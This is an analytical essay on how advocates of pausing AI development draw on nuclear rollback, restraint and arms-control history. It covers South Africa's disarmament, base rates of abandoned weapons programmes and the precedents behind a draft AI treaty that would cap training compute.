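# How advocates of pausing or restraining AI cite nuclear rollback and restraint

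## What nuclear rollback is and where it appears in AI arguments

An AI pause is a temporary or conditional halt to the development of more capable AI systems. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. Some campaigners want a longer halt to the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. Critics of both demands reply that nobody gives up a technology this powerful while rivals pursue it, and advocates often answer with nuclear history. Some states gave up nuclear weapons, others ended their programmes before building any, and the largest arsenals shrank by treaty. Advocates cite these episodes as proof that restraint happens or as a model for an AI treaty. They also cite failures as a warning,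 especially the 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control.

In nuclear rollback, a state gives up nuclear weapons or a weapons programme that it already has. In the strict sense, the term covers only finished weapons that the state built and controlled itself. Nuclear restraint is broader and also includes states that never started a programme or held one back.

Writers often cite other kinds of nuclear restraint instead of rollback. A government that stops before it has a bomb, as Sweden's did, gives up a possible weapon but keeps its existing defences. In arms reduction, nuclear states agree to cut or cap their arsenals but keep some weapons. Nonproliferation is the effort to stop more states from getting the bomb, chiefly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. According to a summary by the NTI, a nuclear-security organisation in Washington, states without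 nuclear weapons promise under the treaty not to seek them and accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). International control, the idea behind the American Baruch Plan of 1946, would have taken dangerous nuclear work away from states and given it to an international body.

How common rollback looks depends heavily on how it is defined. Prosser (2017), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, counts 31 states that have at least had nuclear ambitions since 1945 and lists 22 that reversed course. Only one of the 22, South Africa, possessed weapons. Some reversals did not last. Canada, Egypt and Japan each briefly considered nuclear weapons again, and Iran's ambitions, which lapsed in 1979, returned in 1984. If rollback means only giving up weapons that a state built itself, it is rare. Ten states have built their own nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which does not confirm it,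 and nine still have them.

### South Africa

South Africa's bomb grew out of a civilian project. Stumpf (1995), an official of the country's Atomic Energy Corporation who chaired the committee that later dismantled the weapons, dates the start to 1971, when the mines minister approved a study of nuclear explosives for construction work. He says the official aim changed to deterrence only around 1977, but *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) dates the decision to build a deterrent to 1974. Both men say the government feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa and the Cuban troops arriving in Angola, and expected no outside help because of its isolation.

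South Africa's nuclear strategy of April 1978 had three phases. At first the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had the bomb. If an enemy threatened South African territory, it would privately tell a power such as the United States, hoping that power would intervene. If that failed, it would reveal the weapons publicly or test one underground. The government never went past the first phase. The devices were simple "gun-type" bombs, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. In 1985 the government limited their number to seven. Stumpf puts the programme's total cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate.

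De Klerk took office in September 1989 and soon asked for a plan to dismantle the whole weapons programme. The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, and his written order followed on 26 February. By then, engineers had finished six devices and partly built a seventh. They began taking the first one apart in July 1990, while an independent auditor, a professor of nuclear physics, accounted for the material. The work was essentially complete by the end of June 1991, and South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July. The last of the weapons uranium did not go back to the Atomic Energy Corporation until early September.

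All of this happened in secret. The NPT's obligations begin when a state joins, so South Africa did not have to disclose bombs it had already destroyed, and it said nothing about them for twenty months after joining. IAEA inspectors arrived in November 1991 and spent more than a year checking the country's declared nuclear material before de Klerk told parliament, on 24 March 1993, that some of it had been for nuclear weapons. He then gave the inspectors access to the former weapons sites and their records.

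The inspectors' hardest task was to work out how much weapons uranium South Africa's enrichment plant had ever made. They had to compare the uranium that went in with what came out, but far more of the fissile isotope was in over 270 poorly measured cylinders of waste than in the bomb material. A small error in measuring the waste could therefore hide a large error in the estimate of bomb material. According to the NTI, the IAEA confirmed after inspections between April and August 1993 that South Africa had dismantled the programme completely. The agency's own wording was more guarded. It had found "no indication" that usable weapons components remained, and in the IAEA's *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister* its head spoke of the "difficulty, indeed impossibility, of giving categorical statements" in such matters.

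In the one strict case, a single government gave up a small arsenal, with no treaty partner and no rival that had to disarm at the same time. Outsiders could check the disarmament as well as they did because the government wanted them to.

### Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Libya

Ukraine is the better-known but less clear case. It held the world's third-largest nuclear stockpile when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. It did not have operational control of the weapons, but HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute for strategic studies, notes that Ukraine could have developed them into an independent programme. In 1994 Ukraine pledged to give the weapons up to Russia in return for security "assurances" from Russia, Britain and the United States in the Budapest Memorandum. Belarus and Kazakhstan signed similar agreements. Prosser leaves all three countries off his list because they inherited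 the weapons and did not independently control them. That seems right for a count of states that gave up a working deterrent, though it understates what Ukraine gave up.

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) quotes veiled nuclear threats from President Vladimir Putin that accompanied the invasion.

Libya never had a nuclear bomb, but Muammar Gaddafi's government gave up its weapons programme in 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States. In 2011 both countries took part in the NATO-led air campaign that helped rebels overthrow him, and the rebels killed him. Any government now considering rollback knows that countries that had negotiated the deals with Libya and Ukraine later attacked them. Nobody can show that a nuclear programme would have saved Gaddafi, who was years from a weapon, or that Ukraine could have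 turned the weapons it inherited into a credible deterrent in time.

### Why states give up the bomb

Much of the research on these decisions starts from *Never Say Never Again* (winter 2002–03), in which Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar and former official, asked why the dozens of nuclear states forecast in the 1960s had not appeared. He uses the term nuclear reversal, which CISAC's notice for one of his later talks, *Nuclear Reversal Revisited Again*, defines as a government's decision to slow or stop an officially sanctioned weapons programme. *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation* (Müller and Schmidt, 2010) also defines its subject broadly, as giving up "nuclear weapon activities". *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) uses a still broader definition that includes even small steps away from a weapon. The findings in this literature are therefore mostly about programmes,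 and South Africa is the only case involving an arsenal.

Levite also described what he called nuclear hedging, a strategy between pursuit and rollback in which a state stops short of the bomb but keeps the ability to build one. From the outside, hedging can look the same as rollback. Governments conceal this kind of work, and Levite (2019) warned that the study of reversal depends on good primary data. He still treated buying time as the key part of a nonproliferation strategy. Advocates of an AI pause could fairly make the same point, since a laboratory that pauses but keeps its staff and chips is also hedging.

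The most common explanation of rollback is that the threat went away. De Klerk told parliament that the deterrent had become "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations because there was a ceasefire in Angola, an agreement of December 1988 provided for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave, and the Cold War was ending. Stumpf concluded more generally that a state that armed itself against a real or perceived threat may disarm once the threat is gone. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, a comparison of several countries, similarly concludes that domestic politics and international norms matter but that security concerns are more fundamental. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, is less sure. Drawing on dozens of interviews with South African policymakers, he found that the timing fits the security explanation, but that the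 threat had been remote from the start and the bombs were of limited use against it. He also found partial support for bureaucratic and economic explanations.

An ally's protection can substitute for having nuclear weapons. Scheinman (2021) lists American security guarantees among the reasons so few states have acquired them. But a guarantee works only as long as the protected state believes in it. *Atomic Assurance* recounts that in 1977 the American ambassador in Seoul was still discussing with South Korean officials and scientists how to keep South Korea, an American ally, from working on nuclear weapons.

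The evidence on outside pressure conflicts. Scheinman credits American diplomacy with shutting down undeclared programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and Levite gives the United States the main credit for the general pattern. Petrovics, who studied states that sought weapons between 1945 and 2012, found that lasting offers of cooperation did most to encourage rollback, while coercion carried the greatest risk of speeding up a programme. Iraq and Syria, for example, each redoubled their efforts after an air strike on a reactor. Rupal Mehta's chapter *Theory of Nuclear Reversal*, from a 2020 book, instead argues for combining rewards and penalties, backed by the threat of military force.

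South Africa is evidence both for and against outside pressure. Superpower pressure made it abandon a test site in the Kalahari in August 1977. But Stumpf thought that when the United States refused to deliver reactor fuel under contracts already signed, it pushed South Africa towards the bomb and lost what leverage it had. This may mean that pressure works best when it comes from a protector with something to withdraw, as it did in South Korea and Taiwan.

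Mattiacci and Jones (2016), in *(Nuclear) Change of Plans*, modelled proliferation as a process that states can reverse. They found that states with the technical capacity to build a bomb are more likely to pursue and acquire one, but also more likely to turn back.

A change of leadership clearly mattered in South Africa. Prosser argues that de Klerk's domestic reforms opened the way to international standing that the bomb would have endangered. Möser (2025), in *Disarmament dividend*, likewise holds that rollback needed both the right domestic conditions and a favourable international setting. A more cynical account, with less evidence behind it, is that the white government did not want a government led by the African National Congress to inherit the weapons. Gaddafi stayed in power when Libya gave up its nuclear programme, so rollback does not require a change of regime.

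Saving money explains less about why countries give up nuclear weapons than one might expect. South Africa's bombs cost only $200 million, and its government was more concerned about sanctions and exclusion from trade in nuclear technology.

### What AI researchers take from nuclear history

Little of this research has reached the debate about AI. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that study nuclear history or policy to draw lessons for AI. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked the reference lists of those she found. She included only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations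 for AI.

Hatz sorts the 43 works into four problem areas, which draw on different nuclear episodes. Works on the early governance of a new technology discuss the Baruch Plan and the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, when the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep their results secret. Works on international security draw on deterrence and the Cold War arms race. Those on institutions and agreements use the IAEA, the NPT and the American–Soviet missile treaties, and those on domestic safety rules use the regulation of nuclear power stations. Hatz's account of these works mentions no state that gave up its nuclear weapons.

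Critics of the analogy say that AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to detect than uranium. Hatz replies, in her central finding, that most authors use the analogy to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what to avoid, or to make bold proposals about AI respectable by citing the bold proposals of the 1940s. She distinguishes these uses from copying nuclear policy, and none of them requires the two technologies to be closely similar.

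The reply is persuasive on the claims it addresses, but it does not cover the two that matter most to advocates of a pause: that nuclear history is evidence that states *will* restrain AI, and that it offers a design for a treaty. Both claims depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike in the relevant ways.

### Rollback in arguments about AI

Texts that call for restraint on AI seem to cite rollback in the strict sense only rarely. The clearest example is Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker proposes building mechanisms into AI chips that would let inspectors check what the chips have been used for, and he argues that nuclear arms control has already overcome most of the foreseeable difficulties. He cites South Africa as a supporting detail, because its cooperation in dismantling its nuclear programme helped the IAEA learn how to verify that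 a country has no undeclared facilities. Baker uses the case to support a claim about inspection, not to argue that states would give up advanced AI.

A comment on *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, seems to refer to Ukraine. The commenter argues that each state acting alone has reason to want a nuclear deterrent, even though this raises the danger for everyone, and that the harder task is backing up treaties after states have signed them. The commenter also concedes that keeping the bombs would not immediately have provided a usable capability.

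Other sources cite different kinds of precedent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites past agreements, including the NPT, as evidence of feasibility. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the NPT and its inspectors among its strongest precedents. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites a nuclear arms reduction treaty from the 1980s. The AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas has counted abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, nearly all of which ended before producing a bomb.

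Whether the gap matters depends on what a halt would require. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so stopping short of it would resemble Sweden's decision more than South Africa's. But the leading AI companies' programmes are already large and well under way, and a halt would mean reversing them even though the companies and their governments have a stake in them. Most cases of nuclear restraint are countries that never started a weapons programme, so they are a poor guide to such a reversal. An agreement that also required developers to destroy trained models or surrender chips would be rollback in the strict sense, for which South Africa is the only precedent.

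The circumstances of that precedent also differ from those of an AI race. De Klerk acted once the danger that prompted the programme had receded. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, a critique of the case for a pause, governments increasingly associate AI with survival and military advantage, and each would have to slow down without being able to confirm that its rival had too.

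## The argument that history shows restraint is possible

South Africa is a poor match for an AI race, but the simplest argument for restraint does not depend on a close match. It is a reply to the claim that somebody will build any technology that is possible and useful, whatever anyone else decides. One clear case of a valuable technology left unbuilt would refute that claim. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a short version of it in 2019, paraphrasing the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as saying that "technology happens because it is possible". Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a grant programme on nuclear weapons, quotes Altman in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* and replies that the limited spread of the bomb shows otherwise.

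The argument goes back at least to 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy considered several coming technologies, including AI, and concluded that no shield against them would work. Drawing on the history of nuclear and biological arms control, he called for "relinquishment", a decision "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous". Matthijs Maas, who quotes Joy in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), thinks that Joy's picture of the risks is partly dated, but that people had neglected his question of whether giving up a powerful technology would be feasible.

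Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, quotes a more careful version of the inevitability claim from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom conjectures that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. The conjecture has no deadline, so fifty years of restraint would not refute it, but a pause only has to delay AI. Grace argues that even a couple of years' delay could be worthwhile, because safety research would continue and politics and public opinion might change.

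Robichaud points out that jet engines, microwave ovens, radar and electronic computers date from the same decade as the bomb, and that virtually every other invention of that era spread around the world. A single exception like the bomb proves that restraint is possible, but not that it is likely. To show that it is likely, advocates need to know how often states held back and why.

### Maas's survey of unbuilt technologies

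Maas collected dozens of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. His largest nuclear example is weapons programmes. States undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 of them and abandoned most.

His other nuclear cases are mainly projects that nuclear-armed states dropped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", radiological weapons that would have spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Cost and worries about risk ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas also credits treaty commitments and concern about risk with stopping American work on nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences. One of his cases is about AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's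 research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing, such as simulating nuclear explosions.

These examples vary a lot in how much they prove. Teller's bomb would have been about 200 times as powerful as any ever detonated, and it is hard to think of a military use for it. Ordinary aircraft already did what nuclear-powered ones would have done. A state gives up very little when it drops one design but keeps thousands of other nuclear weapons.

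Maas acknowledges that in some of his cases the people in charge thought the technology would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In others, the cause was political instability, infighting between institutions or diplomatic haggling. He finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure only "in a few cases." He still considers the rest useful because they show that projects can stop for reasons other than technical failure. But those few cases are the relevant precedents for a campaign that hopes to stop AI by persuading people of its dangers.

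Maas's more original argument is that people underestimate how common restraint has been because they remember the weapons that states built and the arms-control efforts that failed, but mostly forget the weapons that nobody built. When they do hear of a cancelled project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large the effect is, and a survey like his has its own bias. Engineers propose far more weapons than any government could afford, so anyone who looks for unbuilt ones will find plenty. A list of them is weak evidence of how common restraint has been without a matching list of the proposals that governments accepted.

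Maas does not think AI will be easy to restrain. The projects that states abandoned unilaterally often had a long and uncertain path to completion, with nothing profitable to sell along the way. Often, a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He finds these features weak or missing in AI, which also lacks many of the features that made agreed bans on weapons possible. He thinks history gives a reason to be less pessimistic, but not a blueprint for a reliable policy.

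### Grace's list and the AI Impacts case studies

Four months later Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made a similar case to people who worried about AI but had dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but whose progress or uptake had been drastically slowed by concerns about safety or ethics. Nuclear energy is second on the list. Nuclear weapons are fifth, grouped with biological and "maybe" chemical weapons, though she adds that "maybe these just aren't useful".

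That hedge matters because no one is tempted by a useless weapon. Grace's list has better examples. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries barely pursue human cloning or human genetic modification, although as far as she knows they never explicitly agreed not to. However, the list does not independently support Maas, since Grace credits his spreadsheet of cases as one of her inspirations.

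She brings up nuclear weapons again when she discusses coordination, which she thinks people wrongly picture as a treaty that every party has reason to break. She writes in passing that even this kind of coordination should not seem hopeless, because the world has coordinated on "some impressive things, e.g. nuclear non-proliferation". Most of her examples are more ordinary, such as that nobody has to enforce a ban on eating sand because almost nobody wants to eat it.

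AI Impacts then studied such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern about harm to others. The first three case studies, by Jeffrey Heninger, covered geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The project's list of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes nuclear weapons only among the "plausible" cases that AI Impacts has not investigated.

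Most nuclear weapons decisions probably would not qualify as restraint, if restraint means resisting a temptation for the sake of others. The leading explanations of rollback are that an ally offered protection or a threat ended, and in either case the government that stopped was acting in its own interest.

Nuclear power fits the definition better. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Heninger's colleague Korzekwa (2023) reports that safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants tenfold and that Italy banned nuclear power altogether. With fewer plants under construction, engineers also learned less about building them cheaply and safely, which kept the technology expensive. But Korzekwa has a serious doubt about all three cases, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public, as cleaner air or earlier vaccines, and it is unclear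 how much any company or government could have kept for itself. He expects that AI's value will by default be easier to capture, which would make the temptation stronger. AI would also be harder to police, since a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine, while a half-built reactor is easy to recognise.

### The pause letter and the debate after it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 and argued that society had "hit pause" on other potentially catastrophic technologies. Its examples, listed in a footnote, are human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. The letter does not mention nuclear weapons.

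Nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute again used an example from biology. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Scientists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, and the conference prohibited certain ones and set rules for the rest. The example was a sensible choice for a letter addressed mainly to laboratories, because the researchers at Asilomar were restraining their own work for a limited time, much as the letter asked AI companies to do.

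On the same day, though, the institute also used nuclear history as a warning. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, described how physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, urged their government in June and July 1945 not to use them on Japan. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Akhil then asked how likely AI laboratories were to pause under commercial and geopolitical pressure.

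By the end of May the Future of Life Institute was also citing nuclear history as encouragement. In *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023), it recommended a pause and international agreements, and called success "neither impossible nor unprecedented". Its evidence included the NPT and the IAEA, which, it noted, governments had created at the height of the Cold War. But neither stopped the two superpowers from building nuclear weapons. According to Robichaud, they still had 57,000 aimed at each other when the Cold War ended.

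Matthew Barnett argued that an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, and Nora Belrose feared that enforcing a pause could lead to permanent tyranny. Heninger's reply, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, relies on the example of nuclear power. Regulation nearly ended the construction of new American plants for decades, while the rest of the economy kept growing under ordinary institutions.

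Heninger calls the evidence from nuclear weapons "mixed". Far fewer countries have them than could build them, and by his count only the United States and France developed them independently. He judges that India, Pakistan and North Korea have reached roughly the level of the superpowers in the 1940s and 1950s. The largest nuclear explosion was in 1961, and test bans have probably helped to keep bombs from getting bigger since then. He also argues that it is much easier to prevent an invention than to stop others copying it. That argument favours acting before anyone builds superintelligence, but the bomb is an awkward example because nobody prevented its invention.

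Later advocates mention nuclear weapons more readily, though they still don't dwell on states that gave them up. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that superintelligence is avoidable. He puts nuclear technologies first in a list of things on which governments have imposed clear limits, but says little more about that history. In May 2025, Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* offered five "existence proofs" against inevitability. Two are nuclear: the 1963 ban on testing in the atmosphere and the 1967 ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit. Sharpe concedes that the test ban merely moved testing underground and that the arms race continued. A campaign statement against superintelligence from the same year was signed by the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, according to the Center for AI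 Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, but its one-sentence demand cites no precedent.

A critic also used a nuclear example in this later debate. Replying to Sharpe on an internet forum, the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that he supports treaties to cut nuclear arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying its whole arsenal at once, because Russia and China could then extort it. By analogy, he opposes an early American pause without a matching Chinese one, because it would shrink the American lead and leave less room to slow down later, when caution would matter more. Another commenter objected that China might slow down too if it depends on copying American models. Shulman granted some of this but still expected the gap to close. His argument does not apply to an agreed pause, and he says campaigners should ask for an agreement between states.

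### How often nuclear programmes stopped short

Advocates' most impressive number is a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in a class of past cases. If Maas's 31 to 38 programmes include those of all ten states that built their own bombs, then 21 to 28 stopped before producing one. Prosser's list of reversals also comes to 21 without South Africa. But the rate depends heavily on which states the class includes.

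| Class of states | Number | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered or ran a weapons programme | 31–38 | 21–28 stopped before a bomb | 68–74% |
| Built their own bombs | 10 | 1 gave them up | 10% |
| First five nuclear powers | 5 | None gave them up | 0% |

The highest figure is also the least reliable, because it gives a government that merely considered a bomb the same weight as one that spent years working on it. The number of states that succeeded is fixed at ten, so every doubtful case a researcher adds makes restraint look more common. These states also did not all decide independently, since the policies of two superpowers influenced many of them. American security guarantees held back some, and Robichaud adds that the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in its own bloc.

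The lowest figure has problems too. The first five nuclear powers are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Five cases are too few to establish that such states never disarm. Even if each had an independent 45% chance of disarming, there would be about a 5% chance that none did. Each also kept its weapons partly because others kept theirs, so the cases are not independent and provide even less evidence than five separate ones would.

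It would be circular to add that none of the five stopped before building a bomb, because a state is in that class only if it built one. A fairer comparison would include every leading power that seriously tried. Germany and Japan both worked on a bomb during the Second World War but did not finish, mostly because they lacked time and resources. It is hard to name a leading power that was close to building a bomb, had no ally to protect it and chose to stop.

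The United States and China lead in AI, and neither has built superintelligence. In that respect they are like the states in the first row. But they lack the conditions that helped those states stop. Neither has a stronger ally that can offer protection in return for restraint, and each has a capable rival. They look much more like the first nuclear powers. Aguirre comes close to saying so in a footnote, where he admits that the record "isn't great" for preventing major powers from developing a technology they strongly want. He therefore argues that both countries must independently decide against superintelligence before an agreement can hold. His example is that no army has cloned or genetically engineered its soldiers. The states in the first row are a better guide for countries that are further behind in AI.

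Nonproliferation counts as a success even with nine nuclear-armed states, but Korzekwa warns that a single AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case matching the record of nuclear power would not be good enough. Suppose each leading developer had a 70% chance of stopping, independently of the others. Two would both stop 49% of the time, and five would all stop only 17% of the time. Real decisions would not be independent, and an agreement could lead developers to stop or continue together. Even so, the share of individual states that held back overstates the chance that everyone will.

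### Whether states gave up only what they did not need

Sceptics can explain most nuclear restraint without crediting caution, by arguing that states stopped when they had little use for a bomb and went ahead when they needed one. The research on rollback largely fits this explanation, as does Grace's aside about usefulness. Sharpe makes a similar concession about biological weapons, which he thinks were relatively easy to ban because armies had more effective alternatives.

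Maas would call part of this hindsight. Once a state has decided against a weapon, it is easy to conclude that the state never needed it. He says states have shown more restraint than rational self-interest would predict, and more than people at the time often expected. The second claim is easier to check because governments and scholars wrote down their expectations.

Robichaud cites a survey by the scholar Moeed Yusuf of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, which found that the overwhelming majority treated the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries as inevitable. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to make atomic weapons had yet resisted the temptation. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. He was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara,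 which named eight states that might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did so by then. India and South Africa followed later, and the other four never built a bomb. After India's first test in 1974, the CIA listed ten more countries with both the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Since then only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have joined the nuclear-armed states.

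This supports part of Maas's argument. If it had been obvious that Sweden or Australia did not need a bomb, well-informed officials would not have put them on the list. They wrongly assumed that countries able to build a bomb would do so.

But the forecasts also changed what happened. Expecting a wave of new nuclear states, the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate against it, and after 1974 exporters of nuclear technology tightened their controls. American allies went without the bomb partly because the United States worked to make it unnecessary. The sceptics are right that many states did not need nuclear weapons, but policy was part of the reason. Heninger similarly says that successful technology bans in general take a concerted effort.

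American forecasters overestimated how many middling powers would build the bomb, but they underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one within months. That mistake is the closer parallel for Washington and Beijing today because it concerned America's main rival.

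The objection about need can also support the advocates' case. If superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, no state needs it either. Grace argues that such a machine belongs with the worthless inventions that nobody bothers to make. Barnett, who disputes much of the case for a pause, agrees that AI developers would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else. He thinks they race ahead because they judge the risks and benefits differently, and that none could gain by leaving the danger to others. A nuclear bomb, by contrast, could protect its owner while threatening everyone else.

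Shulman thinks the US and Chinese governments could stop their own companies from building AI systems that might overthrow them, if they took the danger seriously enough. He adds that they would need to be far more certain of the danger to act while a foreign rival was still competing.

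## The argument that nuclear treaties show how to halt AI

Advocates usually answer Shulman's worry about foreign rivals by proposing a treaty with inspections. For that they need evidence from nuclear history of how rival governments limited each other's weapons, checked the limits and dealt with violations, as well as proof that restraint happens. The treaty drafters borrow actual clauses from nuclear agreements, whereas Hatz found that most writers on AI borrow concepts.

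The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. MIRI's technical governance team published another version the same year in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Both would halt the advance of AI until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

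The versions differ mainly over who is in charge. The website's draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority. In the MIRI paper, the United States and China are at first the only council members, and each has a veto.

### What the draft would limit

Both versions measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and ban runs above 10^24 (a trillion trillion). Developers must report any run between 10^22 and 10^24 in advance, and under the MIRI paper they also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. A separate cap of 10^23 applies to further training of existing models.

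The main cap on training compute is lower than what companies had already used. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. The drafters would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they limit compute instead and set the cap low to be safe.

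The other main limit is on hardware. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. By the drafters' estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the cap of 10^24. A thousand would reach the cap in 12 days.

### The precedents for each article

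The MIRI paper repeatedly cites three agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of missiles. START, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The paper also relies heavily on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

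| Article | What it provides | Main precedents in the MIRI paper |
|---|---|---|
| I | Ban on building superintelligence | NPT; ban on blinding laser weapons |
| II | Definitions and thresholds | Wording from arms-control treaties |
| III | Council and technical body | IAEA's board; INF and START |
| IV | Caps on training | 1974 Threshold Test Ban; START; 1922 Washington Naval Treaty |
| V | Declaration of chip clusters within 120 days | START's data exchanges and inspections; IAEA; CWC |
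| VI | Tracking of new chips; export controls | INF monitoring of missile factories; NPT; Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| VII | Continuous checks on how chips are used | IAEA cameras and seals; START's sharing of missile-test data |
| VIII | Restrictions on research | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; Asilomar |
| IX | Checks on researchers | Jobs programme for former Soviet weapons scientists; IAEA interviews |
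| X | Intelligence, whistleblowers, inspections of suspect sites | ABM Treaty; IAEA; CWC |
| XI | Settlement of disputes | CWC |
| XII | Sanctions, sabotage and force | UN Charter; action against Iran and Iraq |
| XIII | Tests of newly trained models | START's sharing of missile-test data |
| XIV | Amendments and three-yearly reviews | NPT's five-yearly reviews |
| XV | Unlimited duration; 12 months' notice to leave | CWC; Outer Space Treaty; sanctions on North Korea |

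The AI agreement takes its basic bargain from the NPT. States that accept inspection under the NPT may share in peaceful nuclear technology, and states that joined the AI agreement could likewise keep buying and using AI chips. But the NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the AI agreement would hold the United States and China to the same cap as everyone else. The NPT requires the five only to negotiate towards disarmament, and they have mostly resisted doing so. Kimball (2026), who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, writes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that they forced the 2026 review conference to remove any passage that committed them to begin such negotiations.

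The drafters also need their treaty to work better than the NPT has, because they think even one unauthorised superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. By that standard, the NPT has failed four times. The drafters acknowledge that India, Pakistan and Israel got the bomb without signing it, and that North Korea signed but later left.

The Threshold Test Ban is the closest match for the training cap. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground tests above 150 kilotons. This made it harder to develop larger weapons but did not affect existing ones, much as the training cap would leave existing models in use. However, disputes over verification delayed the treaty's entry into force until 1990, sixteen years after the two governments signed it.

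The drafters rely much less on the better-known test ban of 1963, which allowed underground tests because they were hard to detect. They cite it to support a possible compromise in which governments register the largest data centres first and smaller ones later.

### Which provisions would undo existing capability

The drafters cite START to show that states will accept limits below what they already have. The treaty required each side to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. The AI agreement is less drastic, because companies could keep running models they had already trained above the cap, and owners of large data centres would keep their chips under supervision.

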